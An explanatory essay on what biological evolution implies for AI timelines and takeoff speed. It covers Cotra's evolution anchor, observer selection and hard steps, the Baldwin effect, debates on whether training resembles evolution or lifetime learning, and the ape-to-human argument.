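Selection depends on which organisms reproduce, and an organism's reproduction provides very little information about any one of its genes. If a mouse has four young instead of two, its success doesn't indicate which of its thousands of genes made the difference. Useful genes become more common only because, over many generations, they appear in successful animals more often than alternative versions do.

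Gradient descent gets much more out of each trial than selection does. Working out the corrections for all the parameters takes only about twice as much computation as running the network on the examples. Suppose a developer instead used a crude form of selection on a network with a million parameters. A small random change to all of them typically achieves about 0.1% of the improvement from a gradient step of the same size. The best of 1,000 random changes achieves about 0.3%, and finding it requires running the network on the examples 1,000 times. This disadvantage grows with the square root of the number of parameters.

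Even so, a million corrections don't amount to a million bits of knowledge, because they are noisy and many of them reflect the same few facts about the examples. Gradient descent also needs a measure of error that changes smoothly as the parameters change, and it can't set the number of layers in a network. Researchers mostly settle such questions by trial and error, which is closer to selection. When developers reward a model only for completing a task, each attempt yields just a success or a failure, although gradient descent still turns that result into a separate adjustment for each parameter.

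The comparison with random changes also underrates evolution, because mutations arise in genomes full of parts that already work. An accidental copy of a gene can take on a new function while the original keeps its old one. A mutation in a gene that controls other genes can change where a whole structure grows. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of eyes, which are very different in humans, octopuses and fruit flies. All three use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same control genes, which their common ancestor already had.

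Evolution could not have worked by brute-force search. The computer scientist Eric Baum estimated very roughly that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth, while a stretch of 100 DNA letters has about 10^60 possible sequences. The search must have succeeded because useful designs were close to other useful designs and because genomes were organised in ways that made good variants more likely.

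This objection weakens the claim that evolution searched inefficiently, but it doesn't remove the engineers' advantage. They can also reuse working parts, and they can take them from anywhere, whereas a mammal can't inherit an octopus's eye. Much of evolution's search also went into things that AI developers don't need, such as immune systems that keep up with parasites. Shulman and Bostrom add that evolution still produces mutations that have always been lethal, and that it often selects against intelligence because a bigger brain uses more energy and may take longer to mature.

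### Putting a number on the whole search

Cotra's 2020 evolution anchor is about 10^41 operations, or single steps of arithmetic such as multiplications. She multiplied the number of animals alive at any one time, which she assumed was about 10^21, by the computation per second in an average nervous system and by the time since the first neurons. Because tiny animals vastly outnumber large ones, she assumed the average ancestor had the computing power of a nematode, a worm with a few hundred neurons. Over 600 million years, her total comes to roughly 5,000 operations per second for each animal.

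Her lifetime anchor covers only the learning of a single human. If a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, it performs about 10^24 in its first 32 years, or about 10^9 seconds. This total leaves out the natural selection that produced the newborn's brain, which the evolution anchor includes.

AI developers have trained models with more computation than the lifetime anchor. Google's PaLM, a language model from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations to train, and it clearly could not do most human work. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26, one of the largest published figures. That is 500 times the lifetime anchor, but the evolution anchor is 200 trillion times larger than Grok 4's figure. Developers rarely disclose these figures, and newer models may have used more, but even a model that used ten times as much would fall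 short of the evolution anchor by a factor of 20 trillion.

The evolution anchor is very uncertain. Ahuja and Schmidt revisited it during a 2023 mentorship programme and put the upper bound at 2 × 10^40, a fifth of Cotra's figure. They also noted that plausible values for some inputs range over many orders of magnitude, so a fivefold change is small.

Shulman and Bostrom made a similar calculation eight years before Cotra. They assumed 10^19 insects with about 10^5 neurons each, as in a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to include all other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons. A simple computer model of a neuron needs about 1,000 operations a second, so rerunning a billion years of evolution in one year would take 10^37 operations a second. Their full range, which allows for simpler and more detailed neuron models, is 10^31 to 10^44 operations a second, or about 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 operations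 over the year. Cotra's total is near the low end, mainly because she assumed much smaller brains.

Shulman and Bostrom thought engineers could greatly reduce the computation an evolutionary search needs by selecting directly for intelligence, but they had no good way to tell whether the reduction would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

The evolution anchor could underestimate the computation needed to build human-level AI, although writers often call it an upper bound. It counts only the computation done inside nervous systems. Evolution tested animals in the physical world, but a developer who repeated the process on a computer would also have to simulate bodies and surroundings. Shulman and Bostrom argue that simple artificial environments would probably be enough, and might even work better than realistic ones. If they are wrong, the computation needed could exceed 10^41 FLOP.

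### What a bound implies about takeoff

If the bound holds, it limits how much computation developers could need to reach human-level AI. *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends Cotra's method as a way to narrow the range of plausible dates. The evolution anchor had little influence on her central forecast, where it received a weight of only 10%. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 assessment, the forecast barely changes if we keep only the anchor based on the human brain.

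That forecast centred on the 2050s, which the assessment considers about twenty years too late. The main error was underestimating progress in training methods, which has nothing to do with biology. Cotra expected better methods to make computation about 30% more effective each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. With the growth in computing power included, effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the predicted 3.6-fold.

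An upper bound of 10^41 operations is consistent with both gradual and sudden progress. AI systems might improve slightly with every tenfold increase in computation until they match humans at 10^35 operations. Or they might remain poor at most tasks up to 10^34 operations and then improve greatly at 10^35.

Takeoff speed depends on how much more effective computation it takes to get from roughly human-level AI to far beyond it. If it took 100 times more, growth of 10.7-fold a year would supply that in about two years, and growth of 3.6-fold in about three and a half. We can't work out from the evolutionary total whether the factor is 2, 100 or a million, because the total covers only the search up to human intelligence.

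Takeoff could be abrupt even if the bound is far too high. If companies had built enormous data centres for less efficient methods, and researchers then discovered a design for general intelligence that needed little compute, they could immediately train much larger versions of it or run very many copies.

### Intelligence and lucky planets

The evolution anchor also assumes that Earth wasn't exceptionally lucky. If only one in a thousand planets with animals produces human-level intelligence, repeating the search until it succeeded would take around a thousand times as much computation, or 10^44 operations.

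Our own existence doesn't rule out that human-level intelligence evolves very rarely, since every civilisation that evolves will find that evolution produced its ancestors. Shulman and Bostrom compare the possibility that such intelligence evolves on most planets with life to the possibility that it evolves on only one in 10^1000. Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this observer selection effect when weighing the two.

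Under one rule, the self-sampling assumption, observers should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in some chosen group, such as all intelligent beings. Under another, the self-indication assumption, they should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Shulman and Bostrom use a coin toss to show the difference. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand in rooms 1 to 1,000.

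Under self-sampling, heads and tails are equally likely before you learn your room number, because everyone is in your position either way. If you then find that you are in one of the first ten rooms, the probability of heads rises to 100/101, or about 99%, because everyone would be in those rooms after heads but only 1% would be after tails. Under self-indication, you start by considering tails 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Learning your room number favors heads by the same factor, so heads and tails become equally likely.

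Under self-sampling, the fact that we evolved is no evidence that intelligence evolves easily, since all evolved observers would find the same thing, but self-indication makes it overwhelming evidence. If we initially considered the two possibilities equally likely, we would end up considering the one in which most planets produce intelligence 10^1000 times as likely as the other.

Almost no evidence from biology could overturn this conclusion, which many people will take as a reason to doubt the rule. The rule also has the odd consequence that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that it exists. But the rule doesn't favour the hypothesis that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. Intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth, and if it usually appeared early, fewer observers would find themselves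 on a planet where it appeared so late.

### Octopuses, crows and hard steps

Anyone who uses self-sampling alone needs evidence that not all observers would find. Every intelligent species must have intelligent ancestors, but it won't necessarily share its planet with clever animals from other lineages. Shulman and Bostrom therefore look at convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve the same ability.

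The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows split from our lineage about 300 million years ago, and elephants about 100 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Such cases are strong evidence that evolving complex learning from a simple nervous system doesn't require extraordinary luck.

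All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, so convergence can't show that neurons were easy to evolve. Their brains may also work in ways that would never lead to human-level intelligence, much as a program can beat any human at chess without being a step towards general ability. No other living species has reached our level, which is some evidence that it is hard to reach, but the first species to do so might prevent others from following.

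The timing of evolution is a separate clue to how hard intelligence is to evolve. The physicist Brandon Carter saw no reason why the typical time needed to evolve intelligence should be close to the lifetime of a star, so it is probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we would expect to have appeared earlier in Earth's history than we did. Carter concluded that it is much longer, and that intelligence is therefore rare.

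The same reasoning limits how many lucky steps there could have been. Call a step hard if it would usually take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. On planets where every hard step happens in time, the steps tend to be spread evenly over that period, however different their difficulties. The probability that all n of them are finished by time t, out of a habitable period T, is then

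(t ÷ T)^n

Intelligence appeared on Earth after about 4.5 billion years, and the planet may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion, so t ÷ T, the share of the available time it took, is about 0.8. Hanson calculated that only 21% of planets with intelligence would have produced it this early if it required seven hard steps, and about 1% if it required 20. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there were probably fewer than eight hard steps, and that at most one occurred in the six million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. The model could miss some kinds of luck, though. If a poor design for nervous systems usually evolves first and keeps better ones from emerging, that could make intelligence very rare without changing when it appears.

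In a set of slides, Shulman lists three possible explanations for the intelligence of octopuses, crows and elephants. The first is that human-level intelligence is fairly easy to evolve once nervous systems exist. The second is that the step from animals like these to humans was hard. The third is that their common ancestor had, by great luck, a kind of nervous system that was unusually easy to extend. If the second explanation is right, AI developers could match a crow's abilities and then stall for a long time. If the third is right, the developers' main difficulty would come much earlier, in finding a basic design that keeps improving as they enlarge it.

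## Selection across generations and learning within a lifetime

Cotra's evolution anchor is 10^17 times as large as her lifetime anchor. They differ so much because two searches produce every animal's brain, a very long one that shaped its genes and a short one in which it learned. Forecasters disagree about which search AI training resembles. If it resembles the long search, AI systems might improve far faster once they begin to learn well by themselves, as humans did. If it resembles the short search, the fast learning has already started.

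### One number per lifetime

Selection shapes learning because genes guide the growth of the brain that learns. Learning affects the next generation's genes only through the number of young the animal leaves. A mouse that spends a year learning where hawks hunt may leave more young, but none of them is born with that knowledge.

*A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) compares evolution to reinforcement learning, in which a learner changes its behaviour in response to rewards. The reward in evolution is the number of offspring, and it arrives once per lifetime. Selection can therefore favour a piece of knowledge only if genes can build it into a brain, but it can also favour brains that pick up useful knowledge quickly.

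Genes can specify a surprising amount of behavior. Spiders are ready to hunt when they hatch, and a colt walks within hours of birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and each species digs its own kind even when raised by foster mothers of another. Zador argues that selection will prefer innate skills wherever they work as well as learned ones. A species born with 98% of its adult ability will displace one that is born with 50% and needs a month to learn the rest, because more of its young survive that month and they can breed sooner. Learning is worth the delay when an animal needs information that genes can't encode. Genes can make an animal look for trees, but each animal has to learn where the fruit grows.

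### How much a genome can specify

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. A complete table of which neuron connects to which takes about 90,000 bits. The worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits, so it has ample room to specify every connection.

The human genome has about 3 billion letters of DNA at two bits each, so it can hold about 6 billion bits, or three-quarters of a gigabyte. Zador assumes that a human brain has 10^11 neurons with 1,000 connections each. Picking out one neuron from 10^11 takes about 37 bits, so listing the targets of all 10^14 connections would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. *Lost in translation*, a paper on how similar brain structure is across people, cites a much more cautious estimate of one bit per connection, which is still about 17,000 times the genome's capacity.

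The genome therefore can't explicitly list most of the detail, but this doesn't show that experience supplies all of it. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire up a brain of any size. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (Byrnes, 2021) compared the size of the genome with the number of connections in the brain. Byrnes corrected himself after a reader pointed out that a number of connections isn't an amount of stored information, since a perfectly regular grid of 100 trillion connections stores none. He still thinks that people learn almost all their knowledge of the world during their lives.

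Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested how much innate ability a small genome can encode. They trained a network of about 600,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits with 98% accuracy. They also trained a much smaller network, with about 2,000 weights, to act as its genome. Given the labels of two neurons in the large network, the small one produced the strength of the connection between them. A large network built from these outputs recognised 94% of digits before any training of its own.

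On a harder set of colour photographs, a genome 92 times smaller than its network gave 76% accuracy from the start, compared with 89% after full training. To the researchers' surprise, its networks then learned no faster than networks that started with random weights. The experiment therefore shows that a compact genome can pass on skills, but not that it can pass on an ability to learn faster. It also provides little evidence about the speed of natural selection, because Shuvaev and colleagues used gradient descent for both loops.

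### How learning speeds up selection

*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) showed with a simple simulation that learning can help evolution find better genes, even though nothing an animal learns enters its genes. Each simulated organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections and one gene for each. A gene can fix its connection as present or absent, or leave a switch that the organism sets for itself. Only one of the 2^20 possible networks, about one in a million, helps the organism, and a network with 19 of the 20 connections right is as useless as one with none.

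During its life, an organism tries random settings of its switches. If it finds the good network, it keeps those settings. Its offspring inherit its genes, including those that leave switches for the organism to set, but they have to discover the settings again.

Without learning, selection never solved this problem. It could not favor any organism over another until one was born with all 20 connections right. When such an organism mated with an ordinary partner, their offspring usually lost the combination, so on average it left fewer than one offspring with the good network. With learning, the average was above one, and the population solved the problem after producing far fewer than a million organisms.

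Suppose each organism gets 1,000 tries. One with ten correct genes and ten switches has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the good network on each try, and so about a 62% chance of finding it during its life. With an eleventh correct gene and only nine switches, the lifetime chance rises to about 86%. Selection can therefore favour the eleventh gene, although it would be worthless in an organism that couldn't learn. A single wrong gene reduces the chance to zero, so wrong genes disappear. Houghton (2024) writes in *Cooperation as well as learning* that learning gives value to an incomplete set of genes.

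Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. The genes end up containing settings that earlier organisms had to learn, but no organism ever writes what it has learned into its genes. To do that, it would have to work backwards through the whole of development, from the desired brain to the genetic changes that would produce it. In the simulation, organisms that already had more of the right genes were just more likely to succeed.

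The effect fades as the population improves, because organisms can quickly set the last few switches by trial and error and gain little from having them fixed genetically. Keesing and Stork (1990), in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, similarly found that the genes of simulated pattern-recognition networks evolved slowly when the networks learned nothing and also when they learned too much. If every network can learn the task well, differences between their genes hardly affect which ones succeed.

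Hinton and Nowlan chose a problem that is almost impossible for selection alone. They say that biologists who think useful genes usually bring gradual improvements have little need of the Baldwin effect. Their organisms must also recognise the good network when they find it. Under those conditions, a learning trial can help the search almost as much as producing a whole new organism, and it uses far fewer resources. AI researchers already benefit from this because they judge a network design by how well it works after training, so they can find a good design even though its untrained weights are useless.

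### Three ways to match the loops

People who compare evolution with AI match the two loops to machine learning in at least three ways.

| View of training | Counterpart of natural selection | Counterpart of lifetime learning | What it suggests about speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training is like evolution | Gradient descent | What a trained model learns while in use | A jump is possible when models learn well on their own |
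| Training is like a lifetime | Researchers' search for designs | Gradient descent | Fast learning has already begun, so the pace depends on new designs and the cost of training |
| Training is in between | No exact counterpart | No exact counterpart | Evolution gives no clear date or size for a jump |

The most direct argument for a sudden takeoff is based on the view that training is like evolution. Gradient descent shapes a network's weights as natural selection shaped the human brain, and the trained network then acts without further gradient descent. Humans achieved more in a few thousand years of learning than natural selection could have in the same time. By analogy, a network that became a strong learner would no longer need another training run to improve.

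However, human learning looks so fast partly because natural selection is so slow. Even if gradient descent is the right counterpart to natural selection, it is much faster, so we should expect a model that starts learning for itself to make a smaller jump than humans did. Almost everything an animal learns is also lost when it dies, whereas what a network learns in training stays in its weights.

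### Byrnes's case against evolution

Byrnes objects to a specific forecast about how people will build AGI. It has three parts:

- Developers run an automated search, which he calls the outer algorithm, to find an inner algorithm.
- The search does most of the design work, so the developers don't know how the result works.
- The inner algorithm is the AGI, and it can deal with a new problem without any more searching. A person can answer a hard question without waiting for their descendants to evolve.

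Byrnes thinks AGI could well satisfy any two of these, but probably not all three. Developers might use automated search to choose the number of layers in a network but design most of it themselves. Or they might leave the learning algorithm running while people use the system. He finds this very plausible because people also learn as they go, and someone who couldn't update their knowledge during a conversation would be like a person with amnesia.

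Byrnes thinks training a network is like learning within a lifetime. He compares the genome to the code researchers write, and the trained network to an adult. Unlike natural selection, researchers understand much of what they are doing and can change many things at once.

His first piece of evidence is how engineers have copied nature. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, but they didn't breed wings over many generations. He also says that people directly invented all the well-known learning algorithms. He thinks this is because automated search works best for algorithms that take little compute to run and are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run, and they rest on a few simple principles.

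An outer search is least practical if the inner algorithm has to build up its understanding of the world from nothing, as a baby does, because the search can't evaluate a change until the inner algorithm has had time to learn. Byrnes guesses that each attempt would take at least weeks or months with an early system, and possibly more than a year. At one attempt a month, a developer would see 120 results in ten years.

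Parallel runs would help, but they would take a great deal of computation. Choosing the best of 1,000 variants gives about 10 bits of selection, so monthly rounds would give 1,200 bits in a decade. If each variant needed as much computation as training Grok 4, a single round would take 5 × 10^29 operations. Natural selection could act on the results of whole lifetimes because it had an enormous number of animals and hundreds of millions of years. Byrnes thinks human developers would instead study each result and work out what to change, and that any automated search would only adjust a few settings of an algorithm that people had designed.

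Byrnes also expects an algorithm found by search to run slowly. If a network needs a reliable memory and its designers didn't know that, the search might build one from a huge number of multiplications, even though the computer's memory chips would do the job far better. The implication for takeoff works against his general conclusion. If developers did find AGI by blind search, they might be able to make it much faster as soon as someone, perhaps the AGI itself, understood the algorithm well enough to rewrite it.

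If researchers are the counterpart of evolution, then gradient descent is already the fast loop, which removes one reason to expect a jump but doesn't imply that progress will be smooth. Byrnes expects researchers to invent learning algorithms that improve on the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, as the transformer improved on earlier designs. The analogy provides no estimate of how large that improvement would be.

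### What end-to-end training found

The best reply to Byrnes is that language models learn in the context window by a procedure nobody wrote. A model can pick up a dozen invented words from a list, for example. Gradient descent produced this ability because it helped the model predict text. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described another example in an October 2025 interview (Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). Researchers trained networks on pairs of numbers that lay on a straight line, and the networks learned to work out the line from the examples in their context. The researchers found something inside the networks that resembled gradient descent.

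In-context learning also weakens the argument based on how much compute the search needs, because the search doesn't have to wait for a whole lifetime of learning. A passage of training text can serve as a very short lifetime, in which an unfamiliar name appears and the model has to use it correctly a few hundred words later. Gradient descent adjusts the weights after each batch of passages, so one training run can include a huge number of these lifetimes.

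Byrnes anticipated part of this reply. He said his argument was weakest in the case where one search produces both a large store of knowledge and an algorithm that can extend it, and he accepted that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had some of what this case requires. But he saw two difficulties. A model that already knows the contents of a biology textbook gains little from learning to read one, so training that rewards knowledge may not reward the ability to learn. Developers would also have to solve the same problem twice, because the model would need one method of building understanding during training and a completely different one afterwards. He thought they would find it easier to keep the training algorithm running.

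Training on ordinary text partly solves the first difficulty. However much a model knows, it can't know the name of a character in a story it has never seen, so it has to learn the name from the story. This gives it practice at learning over a few pages, but much less practice at building up an understanding of a new field over months, which is what Byrnes had in mind.

Attempts to evolve network designs directly are a weaker reply to Byrnes. According to the 2023 paper *Complex computation from developmental priors*, evolutionary methods had not yet led to the systematic discovery of powerful designs. Systems in which language models propose and test changes to code have since expanded the options for automated search. But people designed the transformer and chose to train it by gradient descent. Byrnes was therefore right about the outer algorithm, but too confident that search wouldn't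 produce a useful learning algorithm inside it.

### Pretraining as something in between

Zador had already suggested in 2019 that neither loop is a good match for training. A network starts with random weights, without the innate structure that evolution gives an animal's brain, so its training has to do the work of both evolution and lifetime learning. He thought "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name as "supervised learning", the usual term for training on labelled examples.

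Karpathy calls pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, "crappy evolution". A newborn zebra can run after its mother within minutes because evolution has prepared its brain. Developers don't know how to repeat that process, so they give models a starting point by training them to imitate what people have written on the internet. He is wary of comparing models with animals for the same reason.

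His interviewer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, objected that evolution gives animals a way to acquire knowledge, while pretraining gives models the knowledge itself. Karpathy agreed that the two differ in this way, but answered that pretraining both stores facts and builds the circuits that let a model learn in context and solve problems. He would like to remove many of the facts and keep this "cognitive core", since he suspects that models rely too heavily on what they have memorised.

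Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave a similar account in Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* in February 2026, when trying to explain why models need trillions of words of training text while people need far fewer. He ranked four human processes from slow to fast: evolution, long-term learning, short-term learning and immediate reaction. He placed pretraining and the reward-based training that follows it between evolution and human learning, and learning in context between long-term and short-term learning.

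Patel asked why companies build special training environments to teach models to use particular programs if models can already learn so well in context. Amodei replied that the aim isn't to teach every skill separately. Early language models trained on a narrow range of text generalised poorly, while those trained on text from across the internet generalised much better. He expects a similar improvement as developers reward models for a wider range of tasks.

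Amodei forecasts a "soft takeoff", with smooth but steep progress. His scale gives little support for this forecast because it explains why models need so much data, but not how quickly they will move along the scale. Models might get steadily better at learning over longer periods, or one new method might suddenly give them something close to human long-term learning.

### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who received the 2024 Turing Award, rejects the idea that pretraining gives a model a good starting point. He argued this in Patel's *Richard Sutton*, an interview published in September 2025, three weeks before Karpathy's. Some opponents say imitation provides a prior, meaning a set of reasonable first guesses that the model can improve through experience. Sutton replies that a first guess must be about something the learner can check. He argues that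 a model that imitates text learns what a person would say, but has no goal that would make one answer better than another and doesn't change in response to unexpected events.

He thinks animals learn by trying things and seeing what happens. Nobody shows a baby how to move its eyes, and squirrels learn about the world without schooling. He wants an AI to learn the same way, updating its weights directly from the results of its own actions, with no separate training phase.

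Patel pointed out that people learn a lot by imitation. An Arctic hunter can't work out from scratch how to catch a seal and prepare the meat safely, and has to copy older hunters. Sutton accepted this but considers it a small addition to the kind of learning that all animals share. Patel also noted that models trained with rewards had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and that this training seems to give them the goal of getting the answer right. Sutton answered that mathematics resembles planning, because the consequences follow from the assumptions, whereas a learner has to discover by experience how the physical world behaves.

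His objection that models have no goal is strongest against models that have only been pretrained, and weaker against those that developers then train with rewards. Reward-trained models still learn in a separate phase, though, after which their weights stop changing.

Sutton's view leaves room for very fast progress later. Every child has to learn about the world from scratch, but a digital system could learn this once, and its successors could start from a copy. Sutton thinks such copying would save much more effort than learning from human text does. If he is right, today's models lack most of a fast inner loop, and progress could speed up sharply when someone builds a system that has one.

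### How fast the inner loop is today

Current models learn quickly within a single context window. Amodei says that models can work with a million tokens, or word fragments. Reading a million words would take a person about 67 hours at 250 words a minute. He describes learning in context as a slightly weaker and shorter-lived version of learning on the job. A new programmer might need six months to learn a company's code, but a model can read the code into its context and start work. According to Amodei, Anthropic's engineers rarely complain that their coding system lacks experience of the company.

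Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code contains most of what a programmer needs to know. His video editors spend months learning his tastes and his audience's preferences. A language model might choose clips from a transcript fairly well, but he can't help it improve over time as he would an employee. Amodei has a commercial interest in a favourable answer, but he and Patel agree that models do this kind of learning less well than people. They mostly disagree about which jobs need it.

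In the Karpathy interview, Patel tried to quantify the difference between the loops. One version of Meta's Llama 3 model has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 0.07 bits of weights per token. When the model reads a token in context, it uses about 320 kilobytes of working memory, 35 million times as much. Identifying one token from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes only about 17 bits, so the model doesn't learn 35 million times as much from a token in context. The ratio still helps explain why a model can quote a chapter it has just read more accurately than one it saw in training. Karpathy compares the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago.

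Long contexts need a lot of memory. At the same 320 kilobytes per token, a million tokens would take up 320 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the weights of that version of Llama 3. Patel said that context windows had grown from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 but had changed much less since, and that people found models less reliable when the context was very long. Amodei regards both the slower growth and the unreliability as engineering problems. Developers need to train models on longer contexts and find enough memory to run them.

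The alternative is continual learning, where a model keeps changing its weights while people use it. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages a network's existing abilities. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls this problem "totally curable" with a method he and his colleagues have developed. He is trying to build such a system himself, so he is expressing confidence more than reporting a result. Amodei said in February 2026 that there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two, and that AI could transform the economy even without it.

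*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* argues that a system can learn continually even if the language model at its centre never changes. For example, a video-editing system could write down which cuts Patel rejected and read its notes before editing the next episode. It would improve with experience, but only through lessons it could put into words and fit into its context.

Longer contexts and better notes would probably let models handle gradually longer jobs. Continual learning in the weights could bring a larger change, because thousands of copies could learn from different jobs and then combine what they had learned, which no animal can do. Sutton doubts that this would be as easy as it sounds, because copies that had learned separately might be too different to merge, and a copy that absorbed another's knowledge might take in something harmful, much as a computer can pick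 up a virus.

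## The jump from apes to humans

A single missing ability, perhaps continual learning, could transform AI. Researchers who expect such a jump often point to human origins. Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees about six million years ago, and only our line went on to build cities and spacecraft. The ape-to-human argument is that AI could also become far more powerful in a short time.

### The premises

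The argument has three premises:

- The split was recent. Six million years is about 1% of the time since the first neurons.
- The two brains have much the same layout, though the human brain is about three times as large.
- Humans have vastly more power over the world than chimpanzees do.

If all three are true, a fairly small change to a brain led to an enormous change in power. Supporters of the argument conclude that a fairly small change to an AI system might do the same.

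Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008) is a dialogue between two observers who have watched life evolve and now see the first humans use language. The believer predicts that groups of brains will design complex machines within centuries. The sceptic answers that chimpanzees share 95% of their genes with humans, so they should be 95% as good as humans at trading ideas. This was a reasonable guess for someone who had never seen what humans could do, but it was completely wrong. When a reader objected that the dialogue was only a surface analogy, Yudkowsky agreed. He wanted to convey how surprising human intelligence would have seemed in advance. The dialogue gives us a reason not to dismiss a sudden rise of AI as absurd, but it doesn't show that one is probable.

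The third premise is true today, but it was much less obvious for most of human history. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and farming began about 12,000 years ago. Before then, perhaps a few million people lived by hunting and gathering, with brains much like ours. They had fire and better tools than chimpanzees, but their advantage was far smaller than it is today, when there are more than eight billion people and a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. Most of the difference in power therefore appeared after the brain had stopped growing, and cumulative culture is an obvious candidate for the cause.

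### Brain size and neuron counts

According to Zimmer's *The Brain* (2011), the average human brain weighs 1,350 grams and the average chimpanzee brain 384 grams, a ratio of about 3.5. To find out how many neurons such differences represent, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel dissolved brain tissue into a liquid and counted the cell nuclei in samples.

Herculano-Houzel found that the number of neurons scales differently with brain size in different groups of mammals. Larger rodents have larger neurons, so their brains contain fewer neurons per gram. In primates, the number of neurons rises roughly in proportion to brain weight. A capybara and a rhesus monkey both have brains of about 70 to 80 grams, but the monkey has about four times as many neurons. The human brain fits the primate pattern, so she describes it as a scaled-up primate brain. A rodent would need a brain of about 35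 kilograms to have as many neurons as a human.

| Animal | Brain weight | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 384 g | about 28 billion | about 6 billion |
| Human | 1,350 g | about 86 billion | about 16 billion |
| African elephant | about 4,600 g | about 257 billion | about 5.6 billion |

The elephant's total shows that a raw count can't explain human success. Nearly all of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. Humans have far more neurons than elephants if we count only the cortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles much of perception and planning. But anyone who chooses this measure already knows that humans should rank first, and it may still rank pilot whales above us, since they have perhaps 37 billion neurons in the neocortex.

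The layouts are also not identical. According to Scientific American's *What Makes the Human Brain Special*, the parts of the brain involved in language and cognition have grown greatly during evolution. So the second premise is only approximately true, and we can't tell from the neuron counts how much the differences in wiring matter.

### Returns on a bigger brain

In *Intelligence explosion microeconomics*, Yudkowsky uses the human fossil record to estimate returns on cognitive investment, meaning how much is gained from bigger brains or more selection. If returns fell steeply, each improvement would take far more investment than the last.

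He points out that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. *Australopithecus* appeared about 4.2 million years ago, with a brain of roughly 450 cubic centimetres. *Homo erectus* appeared about 1.9 million years ago with a brain roughly twice as large, and *Homo sapiens* about 300,000 years ago with one of roughly 1,300 cubic centimetres. The first step therefore took about 2.3 million years, and the second took about 1.6 million rather than 23 million.

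The comparison assumes that the two steps were similar in size. Yudkowsky raises the objection that *Homo erectus* may have its own name because it lived so long ago, rather than because anyone measured its abilities. We can compare skull volumes, but we have no similar measure of mental ability.

The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy. Selection should therefore enlarge it only until the benefit of a little more tissue no longer outweighs the extra energy it uses. Yudkowsky infers from the continued growth of our ancestors' brains that the benefit of extra tissue kept rising, probably because better wiring made each addition more useful. He doesn't treat brain growth as a direct measure of how intelligence increases with size.

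But brains would also grow if it became easier to supply them with energy. Yong (2012), in *Why don't apes have bigger brains?*, describes a study by Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel, who argue that great apes can't eat enough to support larger brains. Cooking provides more energy from the same food, so it may have allowed our ancestors' brains to grow even if the benefit of extra tissue stayed the same. The sceptic in *Surprised by Brains* suggests sexual selection instead. If our ancestors happened to prefer clever mates, brains could have grown for the same reason as peacocks' tails.

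Even if Yudkowsky is right about the cause, his evidence concerns fitness rather than ability. In a contest for mates or food, someone who is slightly cleverer than every rival may have many more children. Small gains in ability could therefore bring large gains in fitness, even if each further gain in ability was harder to achieve. The fossil record is some evidence against a severe slowdown up to the human level, but we can't derive a growth rate for AI from it.

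### More of the same, or a missing component

If the human brain is mostly a larger ape brain, the comparison suggests that scale increases ability. AI developers can test this because they enlarge their systems gradually. AI Impacts adds that if extra hardware brought disproportionate gains, developers should already be using a lot of it by the time they reach any given level of ability. A jump in ability would then require a sudden increase in available hardware or some other discontinuity.

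Progress could still be very fast. If going from chimpanzee to human level takes a network three times as large, and the larger network also needs three times as much training data, then training it takes nine times as much computation. Effective computation in AI has recently grown 10.7-fold a year, and at that rate developers would achieve a ninefold increase in about eleven months. This figure is only an illustration, because nobody knows how to convert neurons into training computation.

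If the jump instead depended on a missing component, AI could remain limited for years despite growing hardware, then improve suddenly when someone finds it. The believer in *Surprised by Brains* lists several possibilities. A slightly better ability to form abstractions might make every later discovery much easier. A brain might become powerful enough to control its own thinking. Learning might compound during a long childhood. Or several such changes might have multiplied each other's effects.

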